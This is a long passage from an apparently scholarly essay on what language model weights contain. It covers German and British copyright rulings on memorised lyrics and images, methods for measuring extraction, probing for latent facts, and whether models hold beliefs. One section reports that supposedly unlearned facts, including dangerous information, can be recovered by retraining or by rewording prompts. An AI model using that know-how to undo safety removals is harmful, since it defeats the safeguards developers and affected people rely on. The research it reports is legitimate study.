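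European law defines copying broadly, and the court read it to cover any physical fixing of a work from which people can perceive the work, with equipment if necessary. An MP3 file counts as a copy, even though compression discards part of the recording and people need a player to hear it. The court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the lyrics were therefore "reproducibly fixed in the models" (translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing, 2025).

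OpenAI objected that its models only reflect patterns in the whole of their training text. LG München I answered that copyright law does not require a separable record of each song, and compared the weights to a kind of JPEG that spreads the information about a picture throughout the file. The court did not decide how memorisation works in detail, and considered it irrelevant whether one calls it storing, copying or reflecting patterns. It therefore did not require two of the marks of a store, separate items and a definite location.

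The court describes memorisation in two ways that are not equivalent. In one passage, the weights must take over the training data completely, while in another it is enough that training enables the model to generate sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. But a system can produce a text without containing it. A short program can print the first million digits of pi, and nobody would say it contains them, because it calculates them.

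Lyrics differ from pi because no rule leads from a song's title to its words. General knowledge of German and pop songs may help with an occasional rhyme, but the rest didn't come from the prompt or the web, so the weights must carry most of what distinguishes this song from others that someone might have written. Unlike the jottings in Wittgenstein's example, from which nobody could work out the text, these weights allow anyone with the standard software to work out the lyrics. To that extent the court was right, and it could reach that conclusion without knowing how the weights produce the lyrics.

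### Photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claims about copying during training and about the images users generate. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, the evidence suggested that all the training took place outside the UK, and Stability had agreed to block the prompts Getty complained about.

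Getty's main remaining copyright claim was about importing. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, which can be an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights were such an article because Stability had copied Getty's photographs to produce the weights. In the judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge emphasises that Getty did not claim that the weights contained any of its photographs. There was also no evidence that the model had memorised any of them.

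The judge ruled that an infringing copy has to be a copy. In an earlier case, a memory chip that held copied data for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy only while it held the data. The judge concluded that the weights of Stable Diffusion had never held a copy and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

An expert witness, Professor Brox, supported this with a calculation of storage capacity. One dataset used in training takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes, so there are roughly 64,000 bytes of training data for every byte of weights. The weights therefore can't store all the training images, but they could store some, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough for more than 30,000 photographs of 100 kilobytes each. The experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones in its training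 data. They thought this happens mainly when the same image appears many times in training, and that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise particular images.

### Where the two courts differ

Taylor Wessing suggests that the two courts reasoned similarly and reached different outcomes because of what each claimant proved. There are good reasons to accept this. GEMA argued that the weights contained the lyrics and had screenshots of the chatbot reciting them, while Getty did not allege that the weights contained its photographs. The legal questions also differed. The Munich court had to decide whether memorising a work counts as reproducing it, and the London court had to decide whether a model that contains no copy of a work can still be an infringing copy.

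Under British law, copying includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means", and the London judge accepted that an article can be intangible, as a file of weights is. On that reasoning, a claimant who proved that a model had memorised a particular photograph might well win.

But the difference in proof does not fully explain the different rulings. The London judge treated learning patterns as an alternative to storing works. OpenAI had argued for the same distinction in Munich, but the court there refused to rely on it. The Munich court had the better view, because a network can store a text by learning patterns if the patterns are detailed enough to determine the text, just as two weights were enough to determine two house numbers. The London judgment leaves it unclear whether an English court would call that storing.

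The same Munich chamber has since used the word less cautiously. In July 2026 it ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, in a case GEMA brought over six well-known works. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno to copy the works in Germany through "Speicherung" (storage) in the form of parameters. Suno had denied that its model contained or stored its training data, according to DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO*. GEMA had prompted the model with each song's lyrics, title and musical style but nothing about its melody or harmony, so the tunes can hardly have come from the prompts.

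### Two appeals and a question for Luxembourg

The law on this is not settled. OpenAI has appealed against the GEMA judgment, and the official record lists the appeal without a decision. In Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), OpenAI objects that the court misunderstood how models work, because they do not store copies of their training data that someone could simply call up. Models do not store copies as a database does, but the court made only the weaker claim that the lyrics are in the weights in some reproducible form, which OpenAI's reply does not address.

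In the week of 9 November 2026, Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in London to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for the EU, but it may not do so soon. The Munich judges declined to refer the GEMA case to it. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, they thought the law was clear enough and pointed out that a case from Hungary was already before the court. In that case, a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, is suing Google over its chatbot, Gemini. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about whether publishers can object when a company trains a model on their articles.

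On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended leaving both training questions unanswered. According to the technology law society SCL, he considered them hypothetical because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that he thinks EU law generally allows training on protected works unless their owners have opted out. The court doesn't have to follow his advice, but if it does, its ruling in the Hungarian case won't settle whether the Munich judges were right about memorisation.

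### How researchers measure memorisation

Researchers can't read a book directly from a model's weights, so they usually test for extraction, which means getting the model to produce a passage of its training text. Cooper (2026) explains the usual standard in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. A match must be at least 50 tokens long (about 37 words), because shorter matches are too often coincidences. The prompt also must not reveal the passage. If someone types out the opening sentence of a *Harry Potter* book and tells a chatbot to repeat it, the chatbot will probably do so whether or not it has memorised the book.

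Cooper says that memorised text is "stored in some form" in the weights, and that a model may have memorised text that nobody can extract. The qualifier "in some form" matters because extracting a passage is very good evidence that the weights store it, but no evidence of how they store it.

By this standard, some models have memorised a great deal. Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, to produce all 300-plus pages of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes tests of 14 such models on 200 books, in which the amount memorised varied by model and by book. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers have also extracted long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

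Because a model may have memorised one book and hardly any of another, a claimant has to show that a particular model memorised a particular work. In *Kadrey v Meta*, an American case about Meta's Llama models, an expert tried to get the models to recite the plaintiffs' books and never got more than fifty words and punctuation marks. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge concluded that nobody could use Llama to read those books. Llama may still have memorised other books.

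Measurements can also go wrong. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper that Cooper criticises at length, researchers trained three commercial and open models further on one author's books, then tested them on books left out of this training. They divided each test book into excerpts of a few hundred words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt, and asked the models 100 times per excerpt to write a passage from the summary in the author's style. They counted every run of five or more words in the output that appeared anywhere in the book, and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books.

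Cooper objects that five words are far too few. A model might write "two cups on the table" without having read the book. Someone who divides a book into 300 excerpts will collect 30,000 passages, about 100 times as much text as the book itself, so some matches could easily be coincidences. The summaries also often contain phrases from the book, and although the researchers removed exact overlaps of five words, other hints could remain. Cooper helped develop rival measures and is not a neutral critic, but these objections are convincing. They don't apply to the paper's longest matches, which are hundreds of consecutive words long and which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper published the criticism because people involved in or planning copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the higher figures.

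### From "contains" to "would produce"

Even a reliable extraction test does not neatly divide texts into those a model contains and those it doesn't. The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives. The model produces a whole passage only if the software picks the right token at every step, so the chance of producing it is the product of those tokens' probabilities.

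Take a passage of 50 tokens, the shortest that counts as an extraction. If every token has a probability of 0.99 once the ones before it are in place, the whole passage has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9⁵⁰, which is only 0.005. Small differences for each token become very large ones over a long text:

| Probability of each token | Probability of producing 50 tokens whole | Probability of producing 500 tokens whole |
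|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | about 10⁻²³ |

It is hard to say whether a model contains a passage that it produces about once in 200 attempts. Someone who tries 100 times has a 40% chance of seeing it at least once, and someone who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to. If the user sets the software to always pick the most probable token, the model produces every passage in the table in full every time, since a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most probable one. The weights are the same in all these cases. GEMA made a related point in Munich when it argued that the randomness comes from software that runs after the model and is not part of it.

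Saying how often a model would produce a passage, given a particular prompt and settings, is more exact than saying that the model contains it. This is a claim about a disposition, and it has the same problem with masks as the conditional analysis, because a filter on the model's answers could reduce the frequency to zero without changing the weights. The weights don't determine how often the model must produce a passage to count as containing it. Researchers and courts have to choose a threshold, as researchers did when they settled on 50 tokens.

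A low frequency can still be strong evidence of memorisation. A model that gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts. Suppose an equally good model that was not trained on the passage would give each token a probability of 0.25. It would produce the whole passage about once in 10³⁰ attempts. We can express these probabilities in bits, counting one bit for each halving from certainty. The first model's probability is just under 8 bits from certainty and the second's is 100, so training on the passage accounts for a difference of about 92 bits.

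The same unit gives a rough idea of how much a model could memorise. If each weight could carry only one bit of this kind, a model with 70 billion weights could memorise 700 million passages at 100 bits each, or 35 billion tokens. One bit per weight is an assumption, not a measurement, and it is modest given that developers commonly save each weight as 16 bits. At that rate, the model could hold only a small part of a training text that runs to trillions of tokens, but it would have room for hundreds of thousands of novels, including Harry Potter.

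### A file that the chatbot reads

Chatbots can also use texts that are stored in the ordinary sense. OpenAI saves the conversations of registered users, who can open them again later. In the Like Company case, Gemini finds news articles online while answering a question and uses them in its answer. An article in a publisher's database has all five marks of a store, as a card in an index does. If the software keeps a file of notes about a user, the chatbot literally has the sort of notebook that Toon thinks we only pretend people have inside them.

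The Advocate General could therefore discuss Gemini's answers without deciding what a model's weights contain. According to SCL's summary of his opinion, whether such an answer falls within the publisher's right to control copying depends partly on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer merely reports the facts or reuses the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original.

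If a chatbot misquotes an article from a database, the database still contains the right words, and anyone can open it and compare. GEMA's lawyers also received altered lyrics, but the weights contained no correct version that they could open, so they could recognise the changes only by comparing the answers with the published songs. An engineer with access to the weights could check which words the model assigns the highest probability at each point, but that would only be another way of finding out what it would produce.

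## Whether a model can have knowledge or abilities it does not show

The best evidence that a model's weights contain a song is that the model can produce the words. But a store can also contain things that nobody ever finds, such as a letter that slipped behind a desk drawer in 1950 and is still there. On the storehouse picture, a person or a model could likewise have a fact that never shows in anything they say. This is harder to make sense of if knowing a fact is an ability, because someone who could never state, use or recognise the fact would seem to lack that ability.

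Suppose a nurse asks the woman for her parents' telephone number and her mind goes blank, but she remembers it an hour later. On the storehouse picture, the number was in her all along and she failed to find it. On the ability account, she kept her ability but something stopped her exercising it, as packing stops a fragile glass from breaking. The two accounts disagree about a number that would never have come back. Researchers can create cases close to this in language models because they can control what a model learns and how.

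### A hundred thousand invented lives

For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. They chose these at random, except that the employer determined the place of work. A program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, and "had a professional role at Meta Platforms".

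They trained small language models from scratch on these biographies. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company Anya worked for, and tested them on the other half. The models' training had included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about those people.

When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, a model learned the texts almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people in the test. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name. A larger model that had read every biography 1,350 times also failed. Varying the biographies made a very large difference:

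| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers about people in the test |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded the same, with the sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five, worded differently and shuffled | 96.6% |

The facts were the same in every row. Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to test how early in a biography they could read each fact from the model's activations. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the last word before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. In the model trained on varied biographies, it was almost always right from the first place they checked, just after the person's name. They conclude that the first model had linked Meta to all the facts before it combined, rather than to Anya, roughly as "whoever was born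 on that date and studied communications at MIT works for Meta".

The first model's weights carry Anya's employer in the way that weights can carry a song. Someone could presumably give the model the opening of her biography, let it recite the rest, and read off the employer. Similarly, many people can't say which letter comes before Q without reciting part of the alphabet. In Plato's aviary image, the model owns the bird but can catch it only after catching several others in the right order.

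So the storehouse picture is right that a model can contain something that a good question fails to reach. But, as with the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted, how the model had learned a fact determined which prompts could elicit it. Whether the model could answer questions about one person also depended on the biographies of others. Allen-Zhu and Li later added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and used only questions about celebrities in the second round of training. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed.

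### From B back to A

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer that B is A, which they called the "reversal curse". GPT-4 correctly named celebrities' parents 79% of the time, but when given the parents' names, it identified the celebrities only 33% of the time. Models could usually work out the reverse if the original statement was in the prompt, so they were capable of the necessary reasoning.

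The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues reported that models did far better on reversed questions if their training text also included passages with the word order reversed. This result doesn't show whether the ordinary model had the reversed fact but couldn't reach it, or never had it, because training on reversed text may teach the model a second fact.

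### Answers that a probe can find

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model's activations reveal better than its answers do. They put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, asking who had married someone, made a product, released a record or written a book. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing.

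The researchers measured knowledge by how often a scoring method ranked right answers above wrong ones. For example, two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs, and a method that ranks the right answer higher in six of them scores 6/8. The researchers tried several methods that rely on the probabilities the model gives to tokens, including one that asks the model whether an answer is true. They compared these with a probe trained on the model's activations for other questions.

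The probe did better for every model and every kind of question. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best rival method, though the gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and only 14% for Meta's Llama. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. Its probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of eight pairs. The probe got all eight right and put "Volvo Buses" first. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the dataset's answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

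Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows these answers perfectly, and they compare its failure to produce them to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. But people in that state usually recognise the word when they hear it. When the researchers asked Gemma whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it gave "true" a probability of 0.98, and it gave the same probability for "BMW Group". Gemma could neither produce the answer nor pick it out. The probe, which isn't part of Gemma, could pick it out. On Kenny's account, the researchers found something in the vehicle of an ability, the structure that would underlie it, but not the ability itself.

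Gekhman and colleagues did find something in the model's activations, because a probe trained on other questions can't have learned who makes the B58. But the probe may have detected something less than knowledge of that fact. The activations might favour "Volvo Buses" for reasons such as that it shares a word with the question and names a real company. Gekhman and colleagues made this less likely by including wrong answers that the model itself was likely to give. They did not test whether the model handled related facts correctly, such as whether the B58 carries passengers, and they list this as a limitation.

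### Facts that come back

A store's owner can also remove one item and leave the rest. Developers sometimes want to do this to a finished model, perhaps because it can reveal private details or dangerous information. Training a new model without that material is expensive, so they use "unlearning" methods, adjusting the weights until the model stops revealing it while trying to preserve the model's other knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressing the information from true forgetting, after which the model behaves like one that was never trained on the material.

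Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights would have turned out the same had the true year been 1949, apart from the random variation that occurs in any training. The mutual information between the weights and the answer is then zero, which means that studying the weights would not help anyone guess the year.

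Nobody can study a model's weights in every possible way, so Deeb and Roger tested indirectly whether unlearning removes facts from them. They chose facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After applying an unlearning method to all of the facts, they retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For facts from the model's original training, its accuracy was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same extra training. This held for all three methods they tried, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. The test was multiple-choice, so guessing explains some of this accuracy, but it could explain the 88% only if the original model had done little better than guessing.

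A simple example shows why this result suggests that the methods suppressed the answers rather than erasing them. Suppose a network can give the founding years of ten organisations, and unlearning makes it add 60 to each, so that it answers 2008 instead of 1948 for the World Health Organization. If we then train it on the correct years for eight of the ten, it may learn to stop adding 60, which would also correct the other two answers. If unlearning had instead added a different random number to each year and left no trace of those numbers, training on eight of the years would not help the network recover the other two.

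*Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes something like the added 60 in real networks, where some neurons learn to suppress the display of a fact without removing it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) provides a useful baseline, a model trained from the start without the material. Further training on other, harmless material should not teach that model the missing facts, but unlearned models tend to recover them.

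The answers recovered through further training weren't in the facts used for that training, so they must have come from the old weights. The recovery therefore tells us about the old model, even though further training produces a different model and that model gives the answers. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports recovering much supposedly unlearned knowledge just by emphasising the relevant words in the prompt.

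Failure to recover a fact is much weaker evidence that it is gone, since another test might still recover it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes complete and irreversible erasure as hard to guarantee, and covers methods that aim only to suppress knowledge. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning works better on facts a model learned in a short extra round of training than on those from its original training.

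### What a model would do if it tried

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose an account on which a model can have abilities it doesn't show. Roughly, a model can do something if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed if it tried. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the way the software picks tokens. Suppose a filter blocks every poem that a chatbot's model writes. The chatbot can't give anyone a poem, but on this account the model can still write one.

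They mention trying because a right answer isn't always evidence of an ability. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model's correct answer doesn't show that it can add. Similarly, a model's refusal to add isn't evidence that it can't.

Trying is hard to define for something that may have no intentions. Harding and Sharadin count a model as trying to add if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding, and they suggest a test with two parts. The answer should change if we replace 23 + 34 with 24 + 34, and it should stay the same if we write "plus" instead of the plus sign. A model that always answers 57 fails the first part. A model that says 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however we phrase the question, passes both, so it counts as trying to add even though its answers are wrong.

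The test gives a sensible result for the model that read one biography of each person. The model fails to answer questions about Anya's employer, and having it recite her biography doesn't count as an answer. A small change to the opening words would probably disrupt the recital, even though it makes no difference to where she works, so the best explanation of the output is that the model is reciting. It can recite her biography but can't say where she works, even though its weights encode the employer's name.

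The test is less helpful for other tasks. In translation, almost any change to the text should change the output, which leaves nothing for the second part to test. The test also can't distinguish between two models that behave alike in all conditions but work differently inside. Harding and Sharadin accept this and say that researchers may have to examine a model's internal workings to decide what it is trying to do. If they do, "it would succeed if it tried" is no longer the claim about behaviour alone that Ryle would have wanted.

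A harder case is a model trained so effectively not to do a task that no prompt can make it try. It might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, just as a woman too frightened of spiders to touch one could pick one up if she tried. Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the model's ability. They suggest also requiring the model to have an available action by which it would succeed, and measuring that action's availability by the probability of the outputs that would count as doing it. This helps, but probabilities come in degrees, so someone still has to decide whether an output that appears once in a million attempts is available, just as someone had to choose how often a model must produce a song to count as containing it.

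### Blocked, only in the vehicle, or absent

An ability that a model doesn't show may be present and blocked. Or the weights may contain something that could underlie the ability, although the model can't use it. Or the model may lack the ability and be quick to learn it. Different evidence supports each of these readings:

| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Present and blocked | The unchanged model succeeds reliably when someone rewords the prompt or turns off a filter, without giving away the answer | No prompt or setting brings success |
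| Present only in its vehicle | A probe or training on unrelated facts recovers the answer, but no prompt does | A model that never learned the fact does just as well with the same probe or training |
| Absent but easily acquired | A model that never had the ability learns it just as fast from the same training | The model learns it much faster than a comparable model that never had it |

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) divides abilities more simply, into latent ones that prompting or steering (adjusting a model's activations as it runs) can bring out and absent ones that require training. By this definition, a fact that only retraining could bring back would count as absent, even if the retraining didn't include that fact. To avoid this result, we also have to ask what the training could have taught the model.

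When further training brings back something a model was meant to unlearn, the model may have kept it all along or learned it again. It is fairly easy to tell which happened for facts that are independent of one another, because learning the date of one treaty doesn't help with the date of another. It is much harder for skills. Suppose a developer tries to make a model unlearn French, and the French returns after training on a few thousand French sentences. Those sentences contain a good deal of French grammar, and a model that had read Spanish and Italian but never French might also learn a lot from them. Deeb and Roger left skill-based questions out of one of their datasets. Harding and Sharadin suggest that if very little training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the model already had it. That inference is reasonable only if a comparable model without the ability would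 need much more training.

On this evidence, Gemma's answer about the Volvo is present only in the vehicle, if it is present at all. The facts that returned after unlearning were at least in the vehicle, and those that returned when the prompt's emphasis changed were only blocked. The ability account can accept all of this, because it allows that a vehicle may be there without the ability and denies only that having the vehicle is enough for knowing. The storehouse picture has more trouble with the biographies, where the model had no single item it could use to answer every question about Anya's employer.

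Which reading is right can matter a lot to people outside research. Suppose a woman asks a company to delete her birth date from its model, and the company uses a method that only suppresses it. The chatbot stops giving the date, which may be enough for her as long as the company keeps the weights private. If the company later publishes the weights, a stranger might retrain the model on other people's birth dates and recover hers.

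## Whether a language model's answers express a single belief, and whose

Gemma usually answered that BMW makes the Volvo B58, but when researchers asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it was just as confident in that answer. If a person answered like this, we would doubt that she had any belief about who makes the bus. We usually ascribe a belief to someone only if what she says and does about a subject fits together. Researchers can test whether a model's answers fit together, but philosophers disagree about what would follow if they did.

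### When to use the word "belief"

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote that a "bare-bones" language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Some readers took him to mean that no system built on a language model could have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, replies that he was writing about how words are used, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work. When he says that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the right word for what lies behind a model's statement, even if it would be right for a person who said the same thing.

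Shanahan thinks the word "belief" belongs primarily to creatures that find things out and then act differently. Someone asked whether a pot is full can go and look, but a chatbot that only exchanges text cannot. He therefore thinks the word fits some systems better than others. It fits the bare model least, since that model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. He considers it reasonable to speak of the knowledge encoded in the bare model but misleading to speak of its beliefs. The word fits a chatbot better. It fits a system that can also see images, search the web or run programs better still, and it fits a system that controls a robot best.

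We can speak of a bare model's knowledge without granting it beliefs, as we do with an encyclopedia. This may seem odd, since anyone who knows that it is raining also believes it, but Shanahan's "encoded" knowledge is like the knowledge in an encyclopedia or the telephone number in an address book.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to Shanahan's original sentence because it moves from what a system was trained to do to how the system does it. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people still keep track of the truth about many things, because this helps them do so. A model might likewise keep track of the truth because this helps it predict text. This is a good answer to Shanahan's original sentence, but not to his clarified view, which doesn't depend on what a model was trained to do. By his own ranking, "belief"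 now suits many chatbots better than it did, since a chatbot that looks up a train time and corrects its earlier answer has found something out.

### Beliefs written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that most theories of belief already allow some AI systems to have beliefs. They mean language agents, which combine a language model with files of observations, goals and plans. In 2023, Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. The software recorded each agent's observations as English sentences in a file called the "memory stream", and gave the relevant ones to the language model when the agent had to plan. One agent, whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting residents to it and asking what they would like to do there.

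Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that this agent has beliefs by the standards of dispositionalists who care only about behaviour and thinking, because it is disposed to act as if the sentences in its file were true. They say it also meets interpretationists' standards, because nobody could make much sense of its day without mentioning the party. They describe its language of thought as English, and say it meets even Fodor's standards because the sentences have meanings and cause what the agent does.

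They acknowledge some exceptions. Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings, such as surprise, among the dispositions that make up a belief, so on his view an agent without consciousness would be a borderline case at best. People who define belief by what psychologists discover about human minds could also deny that a system with such a different design has beliefs.

The storehouse picture is literally true of the memory stream, which has all the features of a store. But the agent also relies on a great deal that isn't in the file. For example, the file presumably doesn't include the fact that people won't come to a party they haven't heard about. The agent sends invitations because the language model learned about parties in training. Counting only the sentences in the file as the agent's beliefs would leave it with beliefs about Tuesday's conversations but almost none about the world in general.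 Any ordinary beliefs it has about parties depend on the model's weights, where nobody has found English sentences.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to read a system's beliefs and goals from its internal workings. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a "thought logging" program that would list them as the system runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

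Such a log would have to record more than which concepts the system is using, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It would also have to distinguish beliefs from goals, since believing that banks often refuse loans to a certain group is different from aiming for them to do so.

Chalmers expects active judgements to be in a network's activations and standing beliefs to be in its weights. But there may be endlessly many standing beliefs, such as the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats, so he suggests logging only active judgements, or searching for the attitudes that someone asks about.

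According to Chalmers, most theories say that what an inner state represents depends on what it carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. Researchers have tested for both in a network trained on the board game Othello. They trained a probe to read from the network's activations which squares held black and white pieces. They then altered the activations so that the probe's reading of a square changed from black to white, and the network's moves fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But the researchers had to decide in advance what the probe should look for, whereas a thought logger would also have to find beliefs that nobody expected.

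Herrmann and Levinstein set out four conditions for calling something inside a model a representation of belief. It should be accurate, so that it generally marks true statements as true. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its denial as true. It should be uniform, working the same way for medicine as for geography. And the model must use it to produce its answers. Each condition can be met to a degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat the representation as a belief.

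Herrmann and Levinstein chose to look inside models partly because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on models. Economists can offer someone a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and see which she prefers. A model can't receive the dollar, and it may not care about money. They also thought models' behaviour was too limited to provide much evidence, but more recent research suggests it provides quite a lot.

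### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used nine models and 500 cases in each of three fields:

- Each medical case described a patient from an American health survey, and the model had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
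- Each game case was a transcript of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model had to judge whether a particular player was one.
- Each scientific case described a social science experiment, and the model had to judge whether people in one condition would score higher on average than people in the other.

They asked the model 16 questions about each case. For three, it had to give the likelihood of something as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". For another, it had to make a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other twelve also called for decisions, but specified the stakes in three ways. For example, in one the model had to screen the patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point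 otherwise. In a third, missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one.

A person who wants the best average result should answer all three questions the same way. At a 20% chance of disease, the bet's average gain (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points) equals its average loss (0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points), so it is worth taking only if the chance is above 20%. Smolin and Wilder asked each kind of question at four levels, with break-even chances of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

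They then supposed that the model has one degree of belief, *z*, about each case, and that *z* determines how likely it is to say yes to each decision:

logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. The values of α and β depend only on the question, and the value of *z* depends only on the patient. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(*z*) is −α/β, and a larger β makes the probability of a yes rise more steeply around that point. Smolin and Wilder required β to be positive, so that greater confidence that a patient is ill never makes screening less likely.

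Suppose a model switches at exactly 20%. The table gives its chance of recommending screening for three invented values of β:

| Degree of belief that the patient is ill | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 63% | 83% | 99.5% |

A model with β = 1 often makes the wrong decision given its own degree of belief, while a model with β = 10 almost always makes the right one unless the case is close.

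To give *z* a definite scale, Smolin and Wilder also assumed that a model's stated probability equals *z* on average. They estimated α and β from one group of cases and tested the formula on new ones. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the three answers.

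The predictions worked well for the strongest models. When a model gave different answers in two cases, the predictions put the cases in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. They worked much less well for weaker models. Giving each case a second hidden number, or using a more flexible formula, made almost no difference.

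Smolin and Wilder also tested the formula on kinds of question they had not fitted it to. They fitted it to two of the three ways of specifying the stakes and tested it on the third, and did the same with the three fields. The formula still predicted answers well for the strongest models. For the best of them, the single probability the model stated predicted over 90% as well as all its other answers combined.

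Weaker models often treated equivalent questions differently. For example, they tended to require a higher chance of disease before accepting a bet than before following an equivalent rule, as people who dislike gambling might. Smolin and Wilder think that even these models can have degrees of belief, because their answers still depend on *z* in a regular way.

This is very close to what an interpretationist needs. One number summarises 16 answers, much as a short rule summarised Dennett's string of digits, and it also predicts answers that were not used to estimate it. An interpretationist can therefore say that a strong model literally thinks a certain patient probably has kidney disease. The evidence covers only judgements about cases described in the prompt, where the questions usually stated what was at stake. We can infer much less from it about what a model would do in a long task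 with goals of its own.

A representationalist may be unconvinced. Suppose a simple program adds up points for a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, converts the total into a probability, and compares this with whatever threshold the question implies. One number would predict its answers almost perfectly, but few people would say it believes the patient is ill. Dennett would reply that we can explain this program just as well without mentioning beliefs, but can't do the same for a strong language model. A representationalist, however, wants to know what is inside the model, which wasn't examined in the experiment.

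The results also don't show that the model keeps a degree of belief between questions. It was prompted to give its reasoning before answering, so it may have worked out a similar estimate afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

### From reactions to the belief behind them

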